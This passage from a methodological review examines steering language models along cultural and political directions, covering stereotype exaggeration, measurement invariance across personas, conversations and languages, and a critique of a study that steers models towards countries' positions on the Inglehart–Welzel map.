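The strongly steered model's average answer is close to what outsiders expect (4.10 against 4.05) but differs from the group's real average by 0.75. Weaker steering matches the real average exactly, but none of the model's answers express disagreement with the statement, while a quarter of traditional people disagree with it. The spread of the model's answers also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows in sampling, so it needs to be compared with the unsteered model's spread. Whether a model should reproduce a group's spread is a separate question, covered under distributional pluralism.

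A formula for exaggeration puts beliefs and steered answers on one scale. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, take it from work by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues:

believed average = group's average + γ(group's average − other group's average)

A γ of zero means the belief is accurate, and a positive γ means people exaggerate a real difference. In the table, γ is (4.05 − 3.35)/(3.35 − 2.65) = 1 for outsiders and 1.07 for the strongly steered model.

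Steering with a difference-in-means direction has the same form. It adds α times the difference between the two groups' average activations. If the model starts at the traditional texts' average, any positive α moves it past that average, just as a positive γ does. If it starts at the secular average, an α of 1 moves it to the traditional average, and a larger α moves it past. Even a direction built from representative texts can produce a caricature if the steering is too strong. The model's answers may not change in proportion to its activations, so only an experiment can show where exaggeration begins.

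The test should use many statements at a fixed α, because with only one statement a researcher can usually find some α that produces the right average. For each statement, the researcher records the actual difference between the groups, the believed difference, and the difference between the model's answers when steered to each pole, then correlates the model's difference with each of the other two. If the model only repeats beliefs, its correlation with the facts will equal the correlation between beliefs and facts. The correlation between beliefs and facts was .98 for the moral concerns, so only the size of the differences and the spread could reveal a stereotype there. For national character it was near zero, so the correlations alone would distinguish a stereotype from a fact. In cases between these, a researcher can put the actual and believed differences in a single regression, as Garg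 and colleagues did for occupations.

Researchers measuring beliefs about a group should ask outsiders what share of its members would choose each answer, because a guess at the average doesn't show how much outsiders think the answers vary. Members should make the same estimates, since they can hold the stereotype too.

### Exaggeration in models' answers about parties

Jeoung and colleagues did much of this comparison with prompts instead of directions. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, such as whether government or private insurance should cover medical costs. In the survey, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale for each question, and respondents had also placed the two parties. The researchers then prompted six models to place the parties on the same scales.

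The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. If γ is the same for both parties, the believed difference is 1 + 2γ times the real one, which is about 1.9 times for people and 2.2 to 4.3 times for the models. The figure for people is close to what Graham and colleagues found with other questions. The models' γ had standard deviations of 0.71 to 2.19, which is large for ten questions. The evidence that models exaggerate more than people is fairly good for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which had the highest γ, and weak for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had the lowest.

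The questions also differed, because voters placed themselves, while the models and the other respondents placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", which can mean its politicians. If politicians are more extreme than their voters, some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. This difference affects people and models alike, so it doesn't explain why the models' γ was higher.

Jeoung and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait distinguishes that group from others. They measure how representative a trait is by a ratio:

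share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. That ratio of more than 5 makes red hair seem typical of the Irish, although about 90 percent of them don't have it. The models' answers only partly fit this heuristic. All six models erred about Democrats in the direction it predicts, but only four did so about Republicans on the election questions.

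Warning the models about the heuristic usually helped. For GPT-4, an index of the weight given to the most distinctive answer fell from 115 to 27 on the election questions, compared with 18 in the survey data. For the small Llama 3 model, the warning raised the index from 11 to 17. GPT-4 may have learned something closer to the real distribution and used it only after the warning. Alternatively, the warning may just have pulled every answer towards the middle, in which case GPT-4 would now understate differences that really are large.

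### Naming a culture and steering towards it

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared naming a culture in the prompt with steering towards it. Each question offered one American answer and one from another country, such as Bill or Sergey for the user's name. They asked each question in the local language without naming a country, and in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

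The models gave the local answer much more often when the prompt named the country than when the language was the only clue. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap was 38 percentage points for Turkey. Putting a word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question closed much of the gap in most models. The models had therefore learned the local answers but often didn't give them based on the language alone.

In longer texts, naming the country had the drawback of making responses more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had the models respond 30 times to each of 24 requests, such as a recipe or a bedtime story. Similarity increased in all five models tested, though hardly at all in GPT-4o. In Gemma 2 9B, the average rose from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also rated the responses as more stereotypical when the country was named.

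To remedy this, they computed a steering vector for each country in Gemma 2 9B by taking the average activation for prompts that named the country and subtracting the average for prompts that didn't. They also built a "universal" vector for each country by averaging the vectors of the other four. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

| Country | Language only | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
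|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63% | 69% | 79% | 89% |
| France | 55% | 59% | 65% | 88% |
| Russia | 53% | 69% | 76% | 88% |
| Turkey | 56% | 68% | 70% | 92% |
| United States | 52% | 61% | 70% | 88% |

Steering recovered about one third to two thirds of the benefit of naming the country, and the steered texts were more varied than texts from prompts that named the country. A vector built only from questions about names also worked on questions about cities and customs, so it represents more than names.

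A local answer can still be a stereotype. In one question about the most common alcoholic drink "around here", the options were rakı and whiskey. Rakı is the famous Turkish drink, so a model can choose it without having learned what people in Turkey mostly drink. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote this type of question, so the "correct" answers partly reflect another model's associations.

An appendix to the preprint by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) reports stereotyping scores from GPT-4o, which compared pairs of texts and picked the more stereotypical one or declared a tie. Texts from prompts that named the country scored 0.13 to 0.40 depending on the language, and steered texts scored 0.09 to 0.27. Compared with naming the country, steering reduced stereotyping most in English (0.40 to 0.16), made almost no difference in Bengali and increased it in French (0.19 to 0.27). Texts with neither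 treatment scored about 0.01, so steering still seems to add a good deal of stereotyping, although GPT-4o never compared these texts directly with steered ones.

GPT-4o is also a limited judge, because it can recognise only what it has learned to treat as a stereotype. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people from these cultures should rate the texts. Such raters might notice, for example, that when asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke and placed it in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When steered towards Bangladesh, it described a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. In these cases the vectors steered the model towards a region more than a country.

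The universal vector might mean only "not American", since every question had an American option. In the preprint, subtracting it worked best for the American questions. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options from five countries. Adding the vector now raised the share of American answers to American questions from 22 to 37 percent, which a "not American" vector shouldn't do. This is some evidence that the vector acts as a general instruction to answer as a local would. Such an instruction would carry no information about the locals, so the answers would be only as accurate as what the model had already learned about each country.

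Steering also reduced accuracy by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by 2 to 4 points on a test of academic knowledge. The TruthfulQA losses appeared larger for questions about stereotypes, superstitions and misinformation than for those about health or science. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering disturbs the model's American defaults. It might also make the model more likely to repeat popular beliefs, which would matter more for telling stereotypes from facts, but they didn't test either explanation.

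### Word associations as a record of the group itself

In a word-association test, participants see a word such as "red" and give the first words that come to mind, so nobody is asked to describe a group. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two models' associations for 881 words with those of people in the United States, Britain, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. They scored how many of each group's associations appeared among a model's top 20, giving more weight to the most common ones.

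Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.5 for the United States, 35.9 for Britain, 33.7 for Oceania and 24.0 for China. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which a Chinese company developed, followed the same order, with 35.9 for the United States and 24.1 for China. The tilt towards American associations may be partly an artefact of sample size. For words about the physical world, for example, the data came from 3,895 Americans, 645 Britons and 513 people in Oceania, and lists from fewer people are noisier and harder to match. Sample size can't explain China's low score, because China had 1,995 participants.

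Dai and colleagues then built CultureSteer, which fine-tunes a model on people's associations and adds a learned transformation for each culture. It doesn't use a difference-in-means direction, despite its name. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. In Llama, the American score rose from 42.5 to 76.1 without the American transformation and to 80.1 with it. The transformation mattered more for Chinese associations in Qwen, where it raised the score from 44.3 to 58.8. On questions from the World Values Survey, CultureSteer improved the match with people's answers by about 2 to 6 points in seven of eight cases and lowered it for Americans in Llama. Training a model on a group's associations can thus bring it somewhat closer to the group's stated values.

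### What the full comparison would need

None of these studies runs the full comparison on a cultural direction. Jeoung and colleagues use the group's answers and people's beliefs but no direction. Veselovsky and colleagues use directions but rely on a benchmark and a judge model. Dai and colleagues compare a modified model with people's own responses but don't collect beliefs about those responses.

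The data for such a test already exist for American politics. A researcher could steer a model along Kim and colleagues' ideology direction at a fixed strength, have it answer the ten election questions, and compare its answers with voters' own positions and with the positions people attribute to the parties. Adding a question about the typical Democratic or Republican voter would remove the ambiguity about whether answers describe voters or politicians.

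Comparing Canada and the United States would be a stronger test, because their stereotypes differ strongly but their measured averages differ by less than 4 points on all 30 traits (again on a scale with a standard deviation of 10). A model steered from "American" to "Canadian" could fill in the same personality questionnaire. If its agreeableness score rose by 15 points, the direction would represent the stereotype, or a style of writing that resembles it, rather than the measured personality of Canadians.

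## Changes in a direction's meaning across personas, conversations and countries

Researchers usually compute a cultural direction once, from short English texts with nothing else in the prompt. They may then apply it to a model that is playing a character, writing in Turkish or far into a long conversation. Interpreting the scores the same way each time assumes measurement invariance, which for a model must hold across instructions and conversations as well as countries.

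### Liberal and conservative personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether telling a model to take a political viewpoint changes how its directions relate to each other. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one of four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message): an empty prompt, or one asking for a helpful AI assistant, "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". Under each prompt, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, using Kozlowski and Boutyline's method.

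With no system prompt, the words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). The assistant prompt produced a weak association (0.21). Under the liberal and conservative personas, words nearer the persona's own side were also nearer "good" (0.75 and 0.79, respectively). The correlation of 0.02 could mean that the model doesn't link politics with goodness by default, or that two opposite links cancel out.

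The cosines between the axes changed in the same way. The liberal end had a cosine of 0.52 with "us" (versus "them") under the liberal persona and −0.48 under the conservative one. "Collective" also had cosines of 0.35 with "strong" and 0.38 with "successful" under the liberal persona, but was almost unrelated to them under the conservative one. Much of the geometry stayed the same, however. For example, kind–cruel was close to good–bad under both personas.

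The changes are too regular to be random distortion. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. They did this in eight models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. They also trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with 69 million tokens for each side. The differences between the two embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with those in the models. The models have evidently learned that the two sides use words differently, and a one-sentence instruction is enough to bring out one side's usage.

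A few pairs of axes may account for much of this agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five largest differences involving the liberal–conservative axis range from 0.76 to 1.00, while the average size across all 528 pairs is 0.10. Large differences have the most influence on a correlation, so both the 0.84 and the 0.64 may mainly reflect that each side thinks well of itself. Some agreement goes beyond that, since soft–hard is among the four most changed axes in this model and in all four Qwen and Gemma models. Recomputing the correlations without the liberal–conservative axis would show how much agreement remains. The partisan texts also come largely from journalists, podcasters and campaigns, so a match with them doesn't show that the personas resemble ordinary voters.

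The changed geometry affects the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis and measured the effect on its choices along another. The cosines between axes under the persona in use best predicted this effect, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one. Cosines from the opposite persona predicted it less well (0.44 and 0.57). A researcher who maps a direction's side effects without a persona may therefore mispredict them when a user asks the model to adopt one.

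### Which level of invariance fails

In the simple model of a score as b + m × attribute + error, a context can change the starting point b, the slope m, or which attributes the score reflects. The result depends on what the context does to the activations:

| Effect of the context on activations | Score on the original direction | Cosines between directions rebuilt in the new context |
|---|---|---|
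| Adds the same vector to every text | b changes | Same as before |
| Rotates the whole space | m changes, and other attributes can enter the score | Same as before |
| Stretches or mixes dimensions unevenly | m changes, and other attributes can enter the score | Different |

Adding the same vector to every text breaks only scalar invariance. A rotation can also break metric invariance. If the attribute's direction turns by 60 degrees, m falls to half (the cosine of 60 degrees), and beyond 90 degrees m becomes negative. Configural invariance fails when the score starts to reflect a different attribute.

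The cosines between axes changed under the personas, so neither a common shift nor a rotation of the whole space can explain the results. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary instructions. They gave six models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what a story is about or what emotion it expresses. Shifts and rotations accounted for much of the change in activations, but only maps that also mix dimensions came close to reproducing how the models arranged the items under the new question.

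In a made-up example with two coordinates, political content and praise, the liberal direction is (1, 0) without a persona. The cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues found between "liberal" and "good" (0.39 and −0.47) would make it about (1, 0.42) under the liberal persona and (1, −0.53) under the conservative one. An enthusiastic film review with no political content, at (0, 1), then scores 0, 0.42 or −0.53 depending on which direction the researcher uses. Praise counts as liberal under the liberal persona and as conservative under the conservative one, which is a configural failure.

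Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the axis is supposed to measure. Two attributes can be related differently in two groups even if a questionnaire measures both equally well. Liberals and conservatives probably do disagree about whether liberal things are good, and a sound measure of their associations should reflect that. But the reversal is a problem if researchers want a fixed scale of how liberal a text is. They could test for such a scale by checking whether politically distinctive words that carry little praise or blame, such as "union" and "pastor", keep their order under every prompt.

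Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt the liberal–conservative axis under each prompt, so their main results don't show how a fixed version would perform. But they found that fixed classifiers for truth and morality, trained without a persona, gave politically slanted results on controversial statements when the model had a persona.

A direction may also change because the task requires it. In *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), models had to say whether an object was to the left or right, either from the viewpoint given in the prompt or from another person's. The left–right directions for the two tasks rotated away from each other in the later layers. When two people face each other, one person's left is the other's right, so a model that answers correctly has to convert between the two somewhere.

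The political personas also made little difference in the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where the association between "liberal" and "good" was weak and similar under all four prompts. The opposite associations appeared by about the middle layers. A scale from an early layer might be more stable across personas, but it would be useless if that layer did not yet represent the text's political content.

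### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A conversation can change a direction's meaning even if nobody asks for a persona. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones, and a direction for ethical answers also reversed.

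The first probe may have detected which answer the situation called for, which usually happens to be the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to work in both. They tested it after replaying two written conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras in which the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. For each set of questions, they computed

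margin = sum of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The margin stayed positive throughout on general science questions but became negative on questions about the topic of each conversation. A change in b that affects both answers equally cancels in the subtraction, so b can't explain the reversal, and m must have changed sign for those questions. Reversing the direction wouldn't fix the problem, because the margin on science questions would then be negative.

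Testing with general questions would not have revealed this failure. To use a "traditional" direction during a long conversation about a user's faith, a researcher would need to test it on texts about faith, after similar conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues think the changes come from the role the model is playing. When they replayed a debate between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories in the context had much less effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models may miss them.

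The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues computed another direction from activations just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering with this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, it made the model less likely to do so. In the consciousness conversation, steering worked as expected throughout. These tests used few conversations, some deliberately strange, and did not include a cultural direction. It is unknown whether an ordinary discussion of religion or politics can have the same effect.

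### From the US Congress to the European Parliament

Political directions mostly come from American data. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment predicting politicians' voting scores from their names, and extended it to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The European members' scores come from recorded votes by the same method as the American ones. Nourji trained separate probes for each legislature and, as a control, trained probes on American politicians' names in a prompt that only asked the model to spell each name backwards. The table gives the rank correlation for the best attention head.

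| Politicians and prompt | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, political statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| European Parliament, political statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US Congress, name spelled backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The gap may arise because the models' training data includes less text about members of the European Parliament, especially in English, or because the European left–right dimension differs from the American one. The age of the European data doesn't explain it, because probes for American politicians from the same years scored 0.80 to 0.87.

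The European results are weak even as a rough sorting of members into left and right. About 57 percent of the members have right-leaning scores, so a probe that detected only each member's side would reach a correlation of 3 × 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.73. All three models fall short of this figure, which is just below the one for party alone in Congress.

Nourji also ranked all the attention heads by how well they predicted the scores. The American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either of them and the control. Information about ideology in the two parliaments therefore tends to be in the same heads. But each head in Llama-2 outputs 128 numbers, so two probes on one head can still be perpendicular. Applying the American probe to European politicians without retraining it would test for a shared direction. Kim and colleagues' American probes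 had moderate success on foreign political parties, which suggests that the directions partly overlap.

Even a much higher correlation would leave metric and scalar invariance untested, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on b, or on m as long as m is positive. A probe could therefore rank European politicians perfectly while placing all of them too far left or underestimating the distance between two of them by half. The control also suggests that much of what transfers is politicians' reputations, since their names alone gave correlations of about 0.7 on a task unrelated to politics.

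### English directions in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used steering to test whether political directions computed from English texts transfer to other languages. They computed difference-in-means directions for 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B from texts labelled liberal or conservative. They then gave the steered model the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. They report that the directions moved the answers towards the intended side in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

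The steering also made many answers unusable because the model refused or wrote something irrelevant. The table gives the average number of unusable answers at the middle of three steering strengths.

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
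| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Unusable answers can shift the scores by themselves. The test's formula adds a constant of 2.41 to the social score, towards the authoritarian side. If unusable answers count as zero, a libertarian model's score will drift towards 2.41 as more of its answers become unusable. This could account for some of the apparent conservative shift in Romanian.

The steering results suggest that the direction has the same sign in each language, but that isn't enough to compare scores between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues also gave the test to seven unsteered models in 14 languages. Of the 91 pairs of languages, 28 had significantly different social scores in the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse, and 53 did in the 32-billion-parameter version. The researchers conclude that larger models develop more distinct political representations for each language. But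 most of the languages were closer together in the larger Aya model, so the extra significant differences may come from more consistent answers within each language.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the test language can change which of two models appears further left. They gave the same test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings in English reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and axis. Subtracting a constant for each language can't fix this, because it shifts every model's score equally and leaves the rankings unchanged. Some of the reversals involve models that were almost tied. New machine translations preserved 12 of the 13 clearest differences between languages, but paraphrasing removed some of them. For example,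 GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the same in both languages with paraphrases.

However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found very few significant differences among five Western European languages, using 239 statements from websites that match voters with parties. The size of the problem therefore depends on the models, the languages and the questionnaire. Both studies measured the models' answers, which can differ between languages even when the internal directions match.

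One proposed remedy is to align the languages before steering. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) rotate each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible, then use a single direction to push answers towards neutrality. They report more even effects across languages than with a separate vector for each. But a rotation preserves all angles, so it can't help if two values are related differently in two languages. It also makes English the standard, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave an English-centred bias.

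Steering can appear to transfer between countries even when the category differs between them. Suppose the first coordinate is right-wing economics and the second is cultural conservatism. A direction built from American texts might be (1, 1), because the two tend to go together there. In a country where cultural conservatives favour redistribution, as Malka and colleagues found to be more common worldwide, the local direction might be (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to the American one. Steering with (1, 1) would still move both scores on the Political Compass Test to the conservative side, but the model would express a combination of views that few conservatives in that country hold. To detect this, researchers could build a second direction from texts by that country's conservatives and liberals in their own language, and compare how the two directions change answers on each issue.

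## What happens when a model is steered along a cultural axis

To check whether steering gives a model the values of people in a particular country, researchers need a scale on which both people and models have positions. Dang and colleagues use the Inglehart–Welzel map. They place three small models on it based on the models' answers to dilemmas, and try to move the models towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

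### From survey items to positions on the map

The language model Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote dilemmas for the map's ten survey items. Dang and colleagues kept 600 of them, 200 each about family, work and the law. They used half to compute the steering vectors and half for testing. They steered Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with 4 billion each.

In each test, the model reads a dilemma with two options, A and B, in random order. The researchers record the score it gives to each letter as the next token, and compute

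P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the letter of the secular or self-expression option, and z₋ is the score for the other letter. They average P for each item, rescale it to the survey's answer range, and run the ten results through the same factor analysis that positions the countries.

Asking the survey questions directly worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10 percent of them, and 30 percent when the prompt described a person from the target country in detail. Qwen gave answers near the middle of the scale to 40 percent, whichever country the prompt named. On the dilemmas, all three models leaned further towards secular and self-expression values than on the direct questions.

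That lean may depend on the test. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also places models from the United States, Europe and China near Western populations. It attributes this less to the models' training data than to the usual procedure of asking ten questions in English and reducing the answers to two numbers. AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused to answer one question, so it could not be given a position. Replacing the missing answer with a zero didn't move it towards Arab countries.

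### How well the dilemmas measure people's values

Two people and a language model checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism. At least two of the three raters passed 296 dilemmas, and all three passed 239. These figures are weaker evidence of the dilemmas' quality than they seem, because the raters passed nearly everything. The two people agreed on 87 percent of the dilemmas, but two raters passing dilemmas at random at the same rates would agree on about 88 percent.

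A better test used 65 people in Vietnam, who answered the ten survey questions and three dilemmas about each. Dang and colleagues report that the survey answers significantly predicted the choices for six of the ten items. The support is uneven:

| Traditional axis | Correlation | Survival axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | .65* | Homosexuality | .57* |
| Respect for authority | .58* | Happiness | .20 |
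| Qualities for children | .41* | Signing petitions | .13 |
| National pride | .12 | Security or self-expression | −.11 |
| Abortion | .07* | Trust | −.30* |

An asterisk marks the six items that were significant in at least one of two tests. Abortion was significant only in a regression. The result for trust has the wrong sign, since people who called themselves more trusting chose the trusting option less often. So on the survival axis, only the dilemmas about homosexuality were shown to measure what they were supposed to. With 65 people, a true correlation of .20 would usually go undetected, so some of the other items may work too. But steering along this axis could change many answers that have no demonstrated connection to the survey item.

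Some of the mismatches have plausible causes. For example, the happiness dilemmas make people choose between happiness and duty, while the survey asks how happy they are.

### How far steering moved the models

Dang and colleagues added each vector at four neighbouring layers, chosen because steering there changed the answers most. A negative α moved the answers in the opposite direction. The effect levelled off at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, but this isn't necessarily a limit on how far the model's values can move. A model rescales its activations before each layer's computations, so once the added vector makes up most of the activation, making it longer changes little. P also can't go below 0 or above 1.

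The best results came from combining steering with a prompt that described a person with the country's typical survey answers. This combination brought the models significantly closer to the target in 22 of 24 cases (three models, four countries and two ways of computing the vector). Qwen's distance from Vietnam fell from 2.97 to 0.30 map units with the combination, but only to 2.87 with the prompt alone. Llama moved much less, from 1.80 to 1.14. Gemma got closer to Denmark with the prompt alone (1.19) than with either form of steering added (1.63 and 2.09).

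The comparison favours steering, because the researchers chose α separately for each model and country to minimise the distance to the country's real position, while the prompt had no adjustable setting. They chose α using held-out training dilemmas, not the test questions. A position on the map also reduces ten answers to two numbers, so Qwen could reach Vietnam's position with answers that differ from Vietnamese answers on most items. Comparing the ten averages one by one would show whether it did.

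Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this spillover with a ratio:

E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended coordinate moved, and a ratio of 1 means that both moved equally far.

| Model | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace | All, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
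| Gemma | .77 | .56 | .77 | .88 | .73 |
| Llama | .72 | .55 | .52 | .81 | .53 |
| Qwen | .81 | .83 | .79 | .73 | .74 |

Adding the prompt helped Llama most. Its ratio fell to .36 on legal dilemmas but stayed at .83 on workplace ones. The prompt describes a country's answers on both axes, so it may have produced the improvement by shifting the model directly, without making the vector more precise.

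The averages combine very different results. When the researchers steered Qwen along the survival axis at an α of 0.2, its workplace answers moved 0.15 towards self-expression, while its legal answers moved 0.22 in the opposite direction, towards survival. Qwen's overall movement on the axis was only 0.0013, so an off-axis movement of just 0.01 would give a ratio of off-axis to intended movement of nearly 8. Gemma's legal answers moved 1.0 on the intended axis and 2.3 on the other, a ratio of 2.3, although the table gives 0.77 for Gemma's legal dilemmas. The paper doesn't specify which strengths and vectors its averages include.

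Steering also lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. Gemma's accuracy fell the most, from 60.8 to 53.0 percent with the combined method. But the detailed prompt alone lowered it to 56.2 percent, so steering accounts for less than half of that loss. Qwen lost about 3 points and Llama 1 to 2.

### Whether the coupling copies a human pattern

Dang and colleagues compare the spillover with the .474 correlation between the two axes across countries, and suggest that the models reproduce a real dependency among human values. Dang and Masud (2026) had made the claim more strongly a month earlier in the first version of the study, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They reported ratios of 0.7 to 0.9, called the coupling "a critical validation" of the models' match with human data, and concluded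 that the models encode "modernity" as a single feature. In the June version, Dang and colleagues say only that the coupling is "not necessarily an artifact" and treat it mainly as a limit on control, though their abstract still says that it mirrors human correlations.

The word "validation" was too strong because no possible result would have counted against the models. A ratio near 0 would have counted as precise control, and a high ratio counted as sociological realism. A prediction in Cronbach and Meehl's sense would have stated in advance how large the ratio should be.

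Such a prediction is possible, but it needs care with units. A correlation has no units, whereas E is a ratio of distances on the map. Among countries, a difference of one unit on the survival axis goes with an average difference on the traditional axis of

slope = r × (spread of the traditional axis / spread of the survival axis)

If countries are equally spread on both axes, the slope is .474, and the models' ratios of .72 to .81 are 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. But if the spread on one axis is 1.6 times the spread on the other, the slope is .76 in one direction and .30 in the other. The human pattern would then match the models for only one of the two vectors.

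The product of the two slopes is r², or .22, which has no units because the spreads cancel. Researchers could compare this with the product of the two ratios from steering along each axis. A product near .22 would match the pattern among countries, while one near 1 would suggest that both vectors move the model along the same line. If both ratios were about .77, their product would be .59, well above the .22 among countries. Dang and colleagues don't report the two ratios separately, so this is only a rough guide.

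E is also unsigned, so a model that became more traditional whenever it moved towards self-expression would have the same ratio as one that became more secular, although only the second fits the human correlation. The plotted paths mostly run diagonally across the map, but readers can't use the published ratios to confirm that the models match the human correlation.

Some spillover may come from how the map is calculated, because each item contributes to both coordinates, though usually much more to one. Suppose, using invented weights, that each of the five survival items has a weight of 0.25 on the survival axis and 0.05 on the traditional axis. If steering changes those five items equally and nothing else, the ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, even though no answer about God, abortion or authority has changed. Researchers could calculate the real figure from the factor analysis without running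 a model, and compare the observed ratios with it instead of with zero.

### Other explanations for the coupling

The two vectors may overlap because of how the dilemmas are written. The same model wrote all of them in one format, and the secular and self-expression options may both usually favour personal choice over a rule, or change over the status quo. This would be the method variance that Campbell and Fiske warned about. Researchers could test for it by building a vector from dilemmas with the same format but no cultural content, such as whether a team should move its weekly meeting. If that vector moved both coordinates about as far as the cultural vectors do, the format would explain most of the coupling.

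Another possible explanation is that the model has one general "progressive" direction. Abortion belongs to the traditional axis and homosexuality to the survival axis, but in American politics they are parts of one dispute. In the authors' explanation, too, the model links the two axes, but the two explanations predict different results on other questions, such as state ownership of business. Across countries, people at the survival end tend to favour state ownership, so a model that copied this pattern should become less favourable to it when steered towards self-expression, while a model with an American idea of "progressive" should become more favourable.

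A third possibility is that the vectors change how strongly the model favours its default answers. The unsteered models favour secular and self-expression options, so weakening their preferences would move both coordinates back at once. The direction of movement fits this explanation. At an α of 0.2, adding the survival-axis vector moved Llama's answers towards survival in all three settings, and Gemma's legal answers too, although by the paper's definition it should push answers towards self-expression. The positive strengths that worked best for India and Mexico also moved the models away from their secular, self-expressive starting points.

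A reversed sign in the code could produce the same result, and Dang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Random disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a negative α reversed the movement. Researchers could test whether the vector weakens default answers by selecting dilemmas on which the unsteered model prefers the traditional or survival option. A vector that weakens default answers should move the model towards the secular or self-expression option on these dilemmas and the opposite way on the others, whereas a vector that represents a value should move it in the same direction on all of them.

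The study tests neither random vectors nor vectors built from dilemmas without cultural content. A vector from non-cultural dilemmas would be the most useful addition, because it would keep the format, answer letters and steering strength the same while removing the values. If steering with it left the map coordinates almost unchanged, researchers could rule out the format as an explanation, then use the questions about state ownership and default answers to distinguish between the remaining ones.

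### Country vectors and a control that ignores the country

Other researchers have built a vector for each country instead of for each axis. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* uses such vectors as a baseline for its own method, which combines the answers a model gives in the role of several people from a country. The test uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. For each of 20 countries, the researchers measure how far the model's rates of sparing the young, the fit, the larger group and so on are from the rates among people there. The table gives the average distance for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters.

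| Method | Distance from people's choices |
|---|---|
| No intervention | .454 |
| Country steering vector | .430 |
| Random dropout, same for every country | .403 |
| Answers averaged over six personas | .364 |
| The study's own method | .346 |

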